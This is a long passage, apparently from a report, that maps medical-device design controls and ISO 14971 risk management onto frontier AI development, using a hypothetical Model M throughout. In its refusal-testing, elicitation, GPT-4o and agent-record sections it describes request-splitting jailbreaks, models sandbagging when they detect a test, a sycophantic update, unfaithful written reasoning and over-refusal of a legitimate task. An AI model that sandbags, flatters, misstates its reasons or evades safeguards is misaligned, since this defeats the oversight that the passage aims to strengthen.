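The requests also have to be independent. A team could produce 300 of them by wording each of 30 ideas ten ways. If the model treated every version of an idea alike, the test would be equivalent to one with only 30 requests, and passing every request would show only that the failure rate was below about 9.5 percent.

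Someone then has to label the replies correctly. Moshood and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for cases in which a model refused a benchmark prompt but complied with a reworded version. The classifiers flagged 312 cases, but human reviewers found that only 19 were real failures in which the harmful intent had survived the rewording. At that rate of false alarms, a good model would fail R1 because of the grader's mistakes. Missed failures could instead let a bad model pass. If a grader catches only 80 percent of real failures, the team needs 373 requests with no recorded failure instead of 299. Human reviewers should therefore check every flagged reply to an R1 request and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

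### Attackers do not choose requests at random

R1 gives the average rate over a pool of requests. An attacker tries one wording, changes it if the model refuses, and keeps whatever works, instead of drawing from that pool. If 1 percent of 10,000 possible wordings succeed, a random request has a 1 percent chance, but an attacker can search for any of the 100 that work. Once someone posts one of them online, other attackers can start with it, and the failure rate in real use may rise far above 1 percent even though the model has not changed.

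Moshood and colleagues' results illustrate this, although their prompts concerned self-harm, violence and bias instead of cyberattacks. Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original prompts. The researchers then ran 1,836 reworded prompts on each model. The 19 confirmed failures amount to about one reply in 200, which would be within a 1 percent limit. Yet one reworded prompt, a request for ethnic slurs, succeeded on the first run and on all four repeats, so anyone who knew the wording could reliably produce the failure despite the low average.

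The researchers wrote their variations without looking at the models' answers. A real attacker would look at them and would probably do better. Most device tests don't have this problem, because a catheter may wear out, but usually nobody is searching for a way to bend it that makes it crack.

R1 is still useful because it shows whether the training worked at all and allows a fair comparison between candidates. But it needs a companion test in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards. The Code of Practice calls for testing under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and further training meant to remove those safeguards. Evaluators should also be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the risk scenario.

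The result of such a test is a statement about effort, such as "six specialists worked for 40 hours each and found two methods", and has no confidence level. The file should give the testers' skills, access and hours, because "no successful attacks" means little if the testers were beginners or stopped after a few hours.

### When tests miss what a model can do

A low score on a test for a danger threshold is reassuring, but many testing mistakes can produce one by accident. The testers may have written poor prompts, given the model too little time or forgotten a tool it needed. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation.

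Xie and colleagues' search for contradictions shows, though it was not designed to, how much elicitation matters. They gave Claude Opus 5 the same document in several ways, with five attempts each. When they put the whole Model Spec into one prompt and asked for inconsistencies, the model reported 16, and the reviewers confirmed none. When they ran it as a coding agent, it reported nine, and again the reviewers confirmed none. It found the five when they sorted the rules into groups and required a worked situation and argument, so an evaluator who had tried only the first two, more obvious methods would have scored it at zero.

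They also tried Claude Fable 5.1, which blocked most requests under Anthropic's restrictions on cyber content, even though the task was to analyse a public document about model behaviour. A low score would have reflected those restrictions rather than the model's ability. For this reason, the Code tells companies to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that artificially lower scores. Evaluators should also vary the model's computing time and tools, and train it further where that would bring out more ability.

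A capable model may also recognise that it is in a test. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming, known in the field as sandbagging. Sandbagging would make Model M look less dangerous than it is. On R1, the error would be that the model refuses in the test and complies in ordinary use. Adding requests would not correct either error, because if all 473 look artificial, the team gets a precise estimate only of how Model M responds to artificial-looking requests.

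The team can reduce this risk by basing some requests on real conversations, with personal details removed, and comparing refusal rates on the realistic and the artificial requests, where a large gap would be a warning. The team can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, although a model can notice without writing it down. These checks don't quantify the remaining error, so the team should describe it in words beside the result in the file.

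### Validating a model with no single intended use

The FDA uses fire alarms in a building as an example. Verification establishes that there is an alarm within 50 metres of every location, and validation establishes that people throughout the building can hear it.

Model M could pass R1 and still be a poor product for people who defend computer networks, if it refused every request that mentioned an attack. Validating it would mean having security staff use it for their normal work. Device makers must validate with production units, or their equivalents, under actual or simulated conditions of use. The FDA warns that some manufacturers have had their best workers build the test units, which hid problems in the ordinary production process. An AI team would make the same mistake if it validated a version with a more careful system prompt or more computing time than customers get.

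The harder problem is deciding which uses to validate. The portable device had one purpose and, after the review, a known group of users, but people will use Model M to write software, plan meals, draft contracts and talk about their marriages. The FDA tells device makers to distinguish between customers, users and patients, whose needs may differ. For an AI model, these might be the company that buys access, the employee who types the request, and someone else affected by the answer. No trial could include a representative sample of all these people.

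The best available approach is probably to validate a short list of named uses and state that the rest have not been validated. Model M's developer chooses programming, defensive security work and general office tasks, because it plans to sell the model for these. For each, it tests the model with the tools and instructions that customers will have, as the Code requires. The validation report lists common uses that nobody validated, such as medical advice, and what the company will watch for after release. This is weaker than device validation because the developer can say that the model is suitable for only three uses out of thousands, whereas a pump maker can say that its pump is suitable for its intended use.

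Declaring a narrow intended use and forbidding everything else in the terms of service would make the paperwork neater, but the company would still know that people were using the model for other things. General test scores don't solve the problem either. Guo and Wolfe caution that their compliance rates don't account for how important each prompt is or how often people make similar requests in practice.

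### What the test record must contain

The FDA's 1996 rule required four things in a verification record: the identity of the design, the method, the date and the people who did the work. That was enough for weighing a device. For an AI model, "Model M passed R1 on 20 May" could refer to any entry in the version list, and the result may depend on settings that nobody thought to mention. The Code's standard is that others should be able to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. For R1, that means recording:

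- the exact weights, system prompt, filters and tools
- the pool of requests, how the team built it, and which requests it drew
- the settings for generating replies, including the computing time and the number of attempts
- the pass mark and sample size, with proof that the team fixed them before the test
- the grader's instructions and version, and the results of human checks
- every reply, including any that the team excluded and the reason
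- what the testers did to elicit ability, and how the test differed from real use
- who ran the test, when, and any departure from the plan.

Saving the replies is important because the results may not be reproducible. Guo and Wolfe's grader is an AI model that scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. If the company retires that grader, nobody will be able to repeat the grading exactly, but people can still read the saved replies and judge for themselves. Saved replies also help if the tested model generates its answers with some randomness, since a second run of the same requests may produce a different number of failures.

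The requests and replies for R1 are also dangerous to publish, because an attacker could reuse any working attack they contain. The developer should restrict access to them and put a summary in the main file, with a reference that an authorised reviewer can follow.

### Model M's requirements

In January the developer adds a matrix to the file. T1, the danger threshold, has no entry in the second column because nobody is trying to reach it.

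| | Requirement or threshold | What the team does to achieve it | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Complies with at most 1% of prohibited cyberattack requests, at 95% confidence | Example refusals, scoring rule, filter | 473 random requests with at most one failure, filter off and then on; separate attack by specialists | Security experts judge whether the answers it does give would help a real attacker |
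| R2 | Helps with at least 95% of legitimate security requests | Examples of permitted work | Random sample of requests from security staff | Security staff use it for two weeks |
| R3 | Fixes at least 70% of 500 faults in company software | Programming tasks with automatic scoring | Run the repaired programs | Engineers use it on current projects |
| T1 | Untrained people break into a practice network more than twice as often with the model as with a search engine | – | Controlled comparison, fewest safeguards | Experts compare the practice network with real ones |

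R1 and R2 conflict, since the easiest way to satisfy either is to fail the other. The team records this conflict and gives R1 priority when a request could belong to either class.

In May the team compares the five candidates on a shared set of requests and picks the third. On 473 new requests, that candidate complies once with the filter off, which is a pass, and never with the filter on. Then, after eleven hours of work, two outside specialists find that they can split a prohibited request into four harmless-looking questions and get a useful answer most of the time, even with the filter on. The team leaves the pass in R1's row and enters the attack directly below it.

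## Recording decisions and reviews as they happen

Model M's matrix now shows that candidate 3 passed R1 and that two specialists then found a way around its safeguards, but not what the team did in response. Somebody has to decide whether to repair candidate 3, release it anyway or switch to another candidate, and in a year the company may want to know why that choice was made. A device maker would take this question to a design review.

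### What a design review must record

The FDA (1997) defines a design review as a documented, comprehensive and systematic examination of a design. Reviewers judge whether the requirements are adequate and whether the design can meet them, and they look for problems. Companies usually hold a review at the end of each phase. The normal order is verification, review, validation and another review, so that reviewers have test results to examine. Planners should expect each review to find problems and should allow time to fix them, because hasty repairs late in a project often cause new faults.

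Routine coordination meetings may not need a formal record, but if participants settle a significant issue, the FDA wants them to write it down. The same rule would make sense for chat threads, where AI teams settle many significant issues.

Participants in a formal review first collect concerns without trying to solve them, then decide what to do about each one. They may do nothing if a concern is mistaken or trivial. The company should document whether the reviewers make the decision or only advise, and how it resolves disagreements. The FDA warns that these meetings can turn into contests in which designers defend their reputations and reviewers score points. When that happens, the clinicians invited to speak for users tend to keep quiet.

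A review can also miss a problem if the wrong people are invited. The FDA describes a small manufacturer whose marketing staff showed a new design to several surgeons, who all thought it was terrific. Nobody asked any nurses, who were the main users, until two operating-room nurses came to the final review and disliked some of the design's features. The manufacturer then changed the design at a late stage and at some expense.

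The old US rule and the standard that replaced it in February 2026 ask for similar reviews:

| | Old rule, section 820.30(e) | ISO 13485, clause 7.3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All functions concerned, any specialists needed, and someone with no direct responsibility for the stage | The functions concerned and other specialists |
| What they do | Hold formal, planned reviews at appropriate stages | Judge at suitable stages whether the results meet the requirements, and propose any necessary actions |
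| What they record | The results, the design, the date and the reviewers | The results, any necessary actions, the design, the date and the participants |

The newer clause is better on follow-up actions because it requires the company to record them. But neither text explicitly requires a record of the reasons for a decision, the options the team rejected or any objections. A sheet reading "Candidate 4 approved, 28 May, no further action", with four names under it, would arguably satisfy both.

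The loss of the guaranteed independent reviewer matters more. At an FDA town hall in January 2026, the agency's Tonya Wilbon said the FDA still expects companies to include people who can provide meaningful oversight. That would be harder for an inspector to check than the old requirement, which depended on whether a particular person had worked on the stage under review.

The old requirement was also fairly easy to meet. The reviewer could work for the same company, as long as they had not been significantly involved in the work under review. The FDA wanted a fresh perspective, on the principle that people close to a design overlook its errors. It also wanted reviewers at least as competent as the developers, which is probably the harder condition for an AI company, because many of the people who understand post-training will have worked on the model. An engineer from another model's team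 could do the review, but may still own shares in the company and want the launch to go ahead. The FDA's idea of independence doesn't address that conflict of interest.

### The drug industry's test of a good record

Including the right people in a review is of limited use if nobody can trust the record of it. Drug makers follow a five-part standard for records, known by its initials as ALCOA, which the FDA describes in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). The standard was written for drug factories and laboratories, but it can be applied to AI without much difficulty.

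- **Attributable.** The record identifies who did the work. If a whole team runs evaluations from one shared account, nobody can tell who changed the pass mark.
- **Legible.** Other people can read the record and make sense of it. The FDA's example is the number 23, which means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. "Candidate 4 scored 71" is no better unless the record also gives the test, its version and the number of attempts.
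- **Contemporaneous.** People make the record when they do the work.
- **Original.** The company keeps the first record or a true copy. For R1 that means the saved replies, since a slide that summarises them is neither.
- **Accurate.** The record matches what happened.

The guidance lets a laboratory exclude a test result for a documented, scientifically sound reason, but the full record must still include the result and the investigation that justified excluding it. The FDA has cited companies in warning letters for using actual samples in what they called test or preparation runs. An AI team could do the same by running R1's 473 requests through a candidate "to check the scripts" and making the run official only if the result looked good. The 95 percent confidence would then be wrong, and readers of the file could not tell.

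Two controls, the audit trail and the signature, support the standard. The audit trail is a log that the computer keeps of who created, changed or deleted a record and when. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), a change must not hide what the record said before. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, for example that the person wrote, reviewed or approved the document. Stating the meaning is useful in AI companies, where a thumbs-up under a message could mean "I agree", "I have read this" or "go ahead".

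The FDA requires a signature and date where ISO 13485 calls for approval, not on every record. It first proposed wording that seemed to require signatures on all records, but withdrew it after companies objected. The FDA also doesn't expect companies to record every change proposed in the very early stages of design. They must start recording changes once they have approved the first design inputs, which for Model M was in January.

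### What AI developers already record

AI developers keep far more records than most device makers, and software makes most of them automatically. An experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases or MLflow, saves the settings of each training run and plots its progress. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, records each saved version with its author's name, the time and a short message. Evaluation software can save each prompt, reply and score. These records are contemporaneous and usually original. But users can often delete runs from a tracker, and anyone with sufficient access can rewrite a Git history or commit code under another person's name. A company can fix this by restricting permissions.

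The main weakness of trackers is that they don't record the reasoning behind a change unless someone types it in. For example, a tracker can show that someone halved the learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights) at 3 a.m. on 9 March, but not what worried that person or what alternatives they considered.

Some AI teams do record their decisions as they work. When Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in 2022, it also published the logbook its engineers had kept during training. The run used 992 graphics processors and took about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers usually responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. At one point they switched to a simpler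 optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), found that progress stalled, and switched back. No one could have learned this from the finished weights alone. The logbook is good evidence that engineers can keep useful records during a large run, but it mostly covers how they kept the training going. It has much less on why Meta wanted a model of that size or how it decided to release it.

Marin, an open project that started at Stanford and went public in 2025, comes closer to a design history. Its developers describe each experiment in a public GitHub issue before running it, other people can comment on the code, and anyone can follow the results as they come in. When training of its 32-billion-parameter model became unstable, the team tried several remedies, including a different optimiser, but none solved the problem. The team then changed the model's architecture mid-run and continued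 from the existing weights. Its published retrospective covers the failed remedies as well as the one that worked. A team can therefore record rejected options and its reasons while research is moving quickly. But Marin's job is easier than a frontier developer's, because it has no trade secrets to protect and doesn't have to decide at short notice whether to release a model to hundreds of millions of people.

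Decisions of that kind are the most likely to go unrecorded. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which people don't think to record how their organisation reached a decision. They were writing about automated decisions on matters such as credit and welfare, but the habit is probably general. Engineers log a loss curve because they'll need it the next day, but the name of the person who overruled a tester seems too obvious to write down, at least for the first few months.

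### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what gets lost. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

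The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to favour some replies over others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged it, but no test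 in the release process measured it, a gap that a traceability matrix would have shown.

OpenAI then had to weigh the good numbers against the testers' unease. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

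The account identifies the people who made the choice only as "we", without names or job titles. It also leaves out how many testers had doubts, what words they used, who heard them, and whether anyone suggested a delay or a version without the new reward signal. A public post doesn't have to include any of this, and OpenAI may have it all in internal records. But the post dates from a week after the release, when everyone knew the outcome. It describes the testers' comments as "hinting at something important", and readers can't tell from that how strong the hints seemed on 23 April. The explanation also changed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, gave the cause as too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account three days later added the interaction between several changes.

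A review record made before the launch would have preserved the testers' own words next to the A/B results, with the name of whoever weighed them. It might also have changed the decision, though that is speculation. "Feels slightly off" is easy to pass over in a meeting, but a reviewer who had to reply in writing would at least have needed to ask what "off" meant. A few more hours of conversation with the model might have answered that.

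OpenAI has since said that it will explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. This is close to a design review, and would be closer if the company also committed to recording objections and who answered them.

One reasonable argument against recording dissent is that people may stop voicing it. When the FDA opened internal audits and management reviews to its inspectors, companies replied that the old exemption had helped to keep those reports complete and useful. The agency answered that other regulators could already read them and that the extra burden would be small, but neither point really addresses whether people would be less candid. An AI company's lawyers might also worry about a file full of signed objections. The best remedy is probably to make objections routine. If every review form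 has a space for them, and someone has to write "none" when there are none, a written objection looks less like an accusation. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists because they encourage box-ticking. "What is the best reason not to do this?" will get a more useful answer than "Were all concerns addressed?"

### When AI agents write the code and run the experiments

All of this assumes that a person made the choice and could explain it. But AI agents, models that use software tools to work through tasks in many steps, increasingly write the training code, launch the experiments and choose which results to follow up. The company can save everything an agent reads, writes and runs, which appears to solve the record-keeping problem.

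However, the transcripts are too long for anyone to read. If 200 agents work on Model M's post-training for 30 days, and each produces 2 million tokens of transcript a day, the total is 12 billion tokens, or about 9 billion words. At 300 words a minute, one person would need 500,000 hours to read them, or 250 years of full-time work. Searching the transcripts helps only if the reader knows what to look for. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything indiscriminately can itself make a process opaque.

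A complete transcript may also omit the reason for a choice. An agent may use a learning rate because it appeared in some example code, without comparing it with alternatives. Human engineers do this too, but a colleague can ask them about it the following week. A fresh copy of the agent will answer the same question fluently, but it will be guessing at the reason from the transcript.

The stated reason may also be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from designing an experiment, so these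 percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. But the result still shows that an agent's explanation can't be treated as proof of why it acted.

A developer can have agents write a short note whenever they make a kind of choice listed in the plan, such as changing the data mixture, altering a scoring rule or dropping a candidate. The note gives the options, the evidence and a link to the relevant part of the transcript. The team can then test a sample of the notes. If an agent writes that it lowered the learning rate because training had become unstable, an engineer can give fresh copies of the agent the same task with the instability removed. If the copies lower the rate anyway, the note probably gave the wrong reason. Testing notes this way is expensive, so it makes sense only for important choices.

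If an agent works through an engineer's account, the history will list the engineer as the code's author. The record should instead name the agent's model version, its instructions, its permissions and the person who assigned the task. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an electronic signature belongs to one individual. The company must verify that person's identity and holds them accountable for what the signature approves. An agent can't be accountable in that sense, so a person has to sign. Agents also shouldn't be able to edit the store that holds their transcripts.

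A second agent that had no part in the work could act as the independent reviewer, and it may well catch errors that people miss. A different model is better than a copy of the one that did the work, because a copy is likely to share the same blind spots, and the FDA wanted an outside reviewer to catch what the designers would overlook. For a decision as important as which candidate to release, the review should also include a person who has read the evidence.

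### Model M's record of choosing candidate 4

After the specialists' attack on candidate 3, the team looks again at the runner-up, candidate 4. It tests candidate 4 against R1 on a fresh set of 473 requests and has an agent repeat the attack on both models. The review takes place on 28 May, and the head of post-training fills in the record before the meeting ends.

| Design review | Model M, 28 May |
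|---|---|
| **Decision** | Candidate 4 replaces candidate 3 as the version we prepare for release. |
| **Evidence** | Splitting a prohibited request into four questions worked in 29 of 40 tries on candidate 3 and 5 of 40 on candidate 4, filter on. Both passed R1. Candidate 4 is worse on legitimate security requests (R2: 96% against 98%) and on repairing software (R3: 71% against 76%), but meets both requirements. |
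| **Rejected options** | Retrain candidate 3 on split requests: about three weeks, and we would miss June. Strengthen the filter only: does nothing if someone steals the weights. |
| **Agents' part** | An agent ran the 80 tries and drafted the comparison. M. Silva read all 80 conversations and corrected two scores. |
| **Objection** | L. Brandt, head of risk: the specialists spent eleven hours on candidate 3. We only replayed their method on candidate 4. It may be just as weak against an attack designed for it. |
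| **Reply** | J. Okafor, head of post-training: agreed, we don't know. The specialists get eleven hours with candidate 4, starting from scratch, by 5 June. If any method works in more than half of 40 tries, we reopen this decision. |
| **After the reply** | Brandt accepts the test but would have waited for it before choosing. |
| **Signed** | J. Okafor, decision, 16:40. L. Brandt, review, 16:52. |

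Brandt's objection is a good one because the gap between 29 and 5 partly reflects which model the attackers had practised on. A file with only the two numbers would have made candidate 4 look safer than anyone had shown it to be. The record also lists the June date as a reason against retraining, which people might be less willing to write down a year later. And it shows that Okafor, whose team built both candidates, made the decision while Brandt only advised. The plan allows this for choosing a candidate, but the board's risk committee decides on the release.

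On 4 June the specialists report a new method that works on candidate 4 in 13 of 40 tries. That is below the limit, so the choice stands. The team adds the result under the record with its own date and signatures, and leaves the 28 May text unchanged.

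## Building the risk management file

The file now shows that outside specialists found a method that got candidate 4 to give prohibited help in 13 of 40 tries, and that the team kept candidate 4. It doesn't yet cover who might be hurt if an attacker finds the same method. Device makers address this in the risk management file, which ISO 14971 requires. The standard began in 1998 as a procedure for analysing risks, became a full process for managing them in 2000, and is now in its third edition, published in 2019.

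ISO 14971 uses terms more strictly than everyday speech does. Van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, explains that risk in the standard combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Mains voltage inside a closed case is a hazard, an open case with a live wire showing is a hazardous situation, and a burn is a harm.

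### The plan and the search for hazards

The manufacturer starts with a risk management plan, which names who will do the work and who can approve it, sets the criteria for an acceptable risk, and explains how the company will collect information after the device goes on sale. *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged reissue of ISO's guide to the standard, advises setting the criteria before assessing any risk, because the results could otherwise influence them. Model M's team fixed R1's sample size in advance for the same reason.

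Next the manufacturer writes down the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The guide's example is a single-use device. Tests showed that users understood the warning against reuse but that some would probably reuse the device anyway. The manufacturer therefore has to treat reuse as a risk, even though its instructions forbid it. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, a white paper from the British standards body BSI, says sabotage is usually outside the scope, but a manufacturer can reasonably foresee hackers. For an AI developer, deliberate misuse is one of the main things to plan for.

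The manufacturer then lists the hazards and the chains of events that could lead from each one to harm. This can happen without a malfunction. A defibrillator gives electric shocks when it works properly, and a model that explains how to exploit a server flaw may be doing what a security engineer needs. BSI advises treating each hazardous situation as a separate risk, because one hazard can lead to several such situations, with different kinds of harm.

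Like the design history file, the risk management file can be an index to documents kept elsewhere.

### A row for an exposed wire

The guide works through an insulated wire that carries 220 volts under a device's cover. Four things have to happen before anyone is in danger:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The insulation cracks | 0.01 |
| The cracked insulation falls off | 0.10 |
| The user switches the device on and the wire becomes live | 0.10 |
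| The user removes the cover | 0.10 |

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises. If the events are independent, it is their product:

P1 = 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.00001

P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm, and it differs for each kind of harm. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives P, the probability of that harm.

| Harm | P1 | P2 | P = P1 × P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
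| Discomfort | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 1 in a million |
| Burn | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| Death | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million |

The manufacturer gives each harm a severity and compares the results with the criteria in its plan. Suppose it adds a switch that cuts the power when the cover comes off, and tests show that the switch fails 1 time in 100. P1 drops to 1 in 10 million and the probability of death to 1 in 10 billion. The manufacturer evaluates this residual risk against the same criteria. It also has to verify both that the switch is in the finished device and that it works.

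The estimate of P1 is less reliable than it looks, because people often open a device that has stopped working, and damaged insulation may be the cause. If half of the users with a damaged wire removed the cover, instead of a tenth, P1 would be five times higher. A real row would also have to specify whether the probabilities are per use, per device or per year.

Some practitioners dislike splitting the probability into P1 and P2. O'Leary called the split "pedagogical and not practical" in a professional forum (Bills and O'Leary (2023), in *Probability of Occurrence*), and the standard doesn't require it. The split still helps an AI developer, because readers of a single combined figure couldn't tell how much of it was guesswork. The developer can test how often its model gives dangerous help, which belongs in P1, but it usually can't see what people do with that help, which belongs in P2.

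### Why warnings come last

ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information such as warnings and training. It can combine all three. The guide applies the ranking to a ventilator whose software might fail and force air into a patient's lungs at too high a pressure. The best control is a blower that can't produce that much pressure. The next best is a valve that releases it, and the third is an instruction to use only the manufacturer's hose. Sometimes the design can't remove the risk. For example, an X-ray machine always gives off some stray radiation, so hospitals need lead shields.

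The reason for this order is that a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) try to apply the order to AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They put filtering the training data first, because a model that never learned something dangerous can't easily pass it on. Further training to change the model's behaviour comes second, followed by outside filters and monitoring, and finally information for other organisations. The evidence for filtering is mixed. Filtering seems able to keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

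Refusal training is hard to place in this order. It changes the weights, so it looks like part of the design, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the model and a determined user can often reach it. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A risk file should probably count refusal training as a guard, because calling it a safer design would overstate how permanent it is.

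Warnings are even less effective against misuse. A warning not to reuse a syringe helps people who don't want to infect anyone, but an attacker learns nothing new from a rule against cyberattacks. It would be more useful to warn potential victims, for example by telling a software maintainer about a flaw before releasing the model that found it.

Controls can also create new risks, so the manufacturer has to check for these. If it can't practicably reduce a risk any further, it may weigh the remaining risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits aren't large enough, it has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. It then considers all the remaining risks together. BSI warns that several small risks may add up to a large one, and that using a single control for two independent risks can cause problems. The second warning matters for AI developers, who may rely on a single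 filter to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, fraud and weapons.

Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer checks whether it has carried out the risk management plan. After the release, it monitors complaints and accidents, and it has to look for information as well as wait for reports. If burns turn out to be more common than the row's estimate, the manufacturer has to correct the row and review the controls again.

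### When nobody can estimate the probability

A manufacturer can estimate how often wire insulation cracks by testing many wires, but software doesn't wear out. A programming error has no effect until particular inputs trigger it, and then it causes the same failure every time. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* therefore advises manufacturers to look for errors that could cause harm instead of estimating how likely they are. In most cases, manufacturers have to judge the risk on severity alone.

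The Bureau of Indian Standards' text extends this approach to other risks whose probability nobody can estimate, including sabotage and new hazards that scientists don't yet understand. It offers several options:

- **Give a wide range or an upper limit.** This is better than an exact figure that nobody can support.
- **Set the unknown factor to 1.** If P2 for the exposed wire were unknown, the manufacturer could assume that everyone who opened the cover was hurt. P would then be 1 in 100,000, which might still be low enough.
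- **Use severity alone.** Controls should then aim to prevent the hazardous situation altogether, or to stop it from causing harm. If neither is possible, they should make the harm less severe.

An older version of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, told manufacturers to assume a 100 percent probability that the software would malfunction. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes a committee member's explanation that this assumption was meant only for sorting software into safety classes, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. If manufacturers also assumed certain failure when judging risks, they would find almost any software unacceptable.

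A rare software fault, like a rare jailbreak, can become common once an attacker knows how to trigger it. Quality Digest gives the example of a timing error that occurs by chance only once in 10,000 runs.

An AI catastrophe, such as an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, could fall into all three of the difficult categories, since it could involve software, sabotage and a hazard that nobody has seen before. Past experience provides only a weak upper limit on the risk. Even 100 model-years without a catastrophe, such as 20 models in use for five years each, would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 3 percent a year per model. This also assumes that future models will be no more dangerous than past ones, which people dispute.

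An AI developer that followed the device makers' practice couldn't dismiss a catastrophe as unlikely without evidence. It would have to concentrate on keeping the dangerous situation from arising. This seems right, but scoring by severity alone wouldn't help anyone choose between very capable models. Someone can imagine a route from almost any of them to a terrible outcome, so almost all would get the highest score. As a partial remedy, the ISO guide suggests demanding more rigorous development as the possible harm gets worse and outside protections get weaker. However, it only presumes that rigorous work makes faults less likely, and offers no way to calculate by how much.

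Severity ratings work better for the ventilator than for frontier models because the ventilator's worst failure affects one patient at a time and its weak blower limits what the software can do. Frontier models have few controls that dependable. The closest are probably limits on which systems a model can reach and who can use it.

### The 2026 guide for machine learning

In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that contain machine learning. It adds no steps or requirements to that standard. The final draft, published by Slovenia's standards body as *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 — Part 2* (SIST, 2026), goes through the existing steps and explains what is different when software learns from data. For example, the risk team should include people who understand how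 the model learns and what its data mean in a clinic. The maker should also decide what counts as adequate performance before developing the model, and keep the test data separate from the training data.

*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, finds the table of hazards the most useful part of the guide it reviews. The table's 15 rows cover problems such as poor data, bias and users who trust the device too much, each with a chain of events and possible controls. The guide also has a six-level scale for how independently a device acts, from manual support to full autonomy. NSF's main practical complaint is that the guide identifies concerns but rarely explains how to measure them. For instance, it mentions the need for a large enough sample without working out how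 large.

The guide doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, as ISO (2026) states in its summary. NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because such models fit the guide's own definition of machine learning. Consider a device that uses a language model only to sort X-ray reports into "urgent" and "routine". It has two possible outputs, and doctors can check whether each one is right. Most of the guide's advice would suit this device, but the exclusion, taken literally, covers it. NSF expects makers of such devices to decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies and to justify that decision in their risk files.

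There is still a sensible reason for the exclusion. The guide suits models with a limited set of outputs and a known right answer, and an open-ended conversation has neither. Model M is clearly excluded. Its developer can borrow the table's format and the advice on who should be on the team, but has to apply ISO 14971 without a specialised guide.

### What frontier safety frameworks include and leave out

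The AI developer's equivalent of a risk plan is a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which severe risks a company will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too capable. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, like Model M's T1. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 14971 and several general risk standards. The table combines its findings with those of the 2026 paper on open problems.

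| Step in ISO 14971 | What the frameworks had in 2025 | What most of them lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Named decision-makers and thresholds set in advance | Reasons for choosing those thresholds |
| Finding hazards | A fixed list of severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | A systematic way to find others |
| Chain to harm | Some threat scenarios | Detailed, published versions of them |
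| Estimation | Extensive tests of what models can do | A way to turn test scores into probability and severity |
| Evaluation | Decisions tied to thresholds | An account of how the company weighs evidence and uncertainty |
| Controls | Safeguards for each level of capability | A plan for putting them in place and showing that they are sufficient |
| Residual risk | An assessment by Meta and a comparison with benefits by Microsoft | A common procedure, and a judgement on all the risks together |
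| Monitoring | Channels for reporting incidents | A routine way to correct earlier estimates using real harms |

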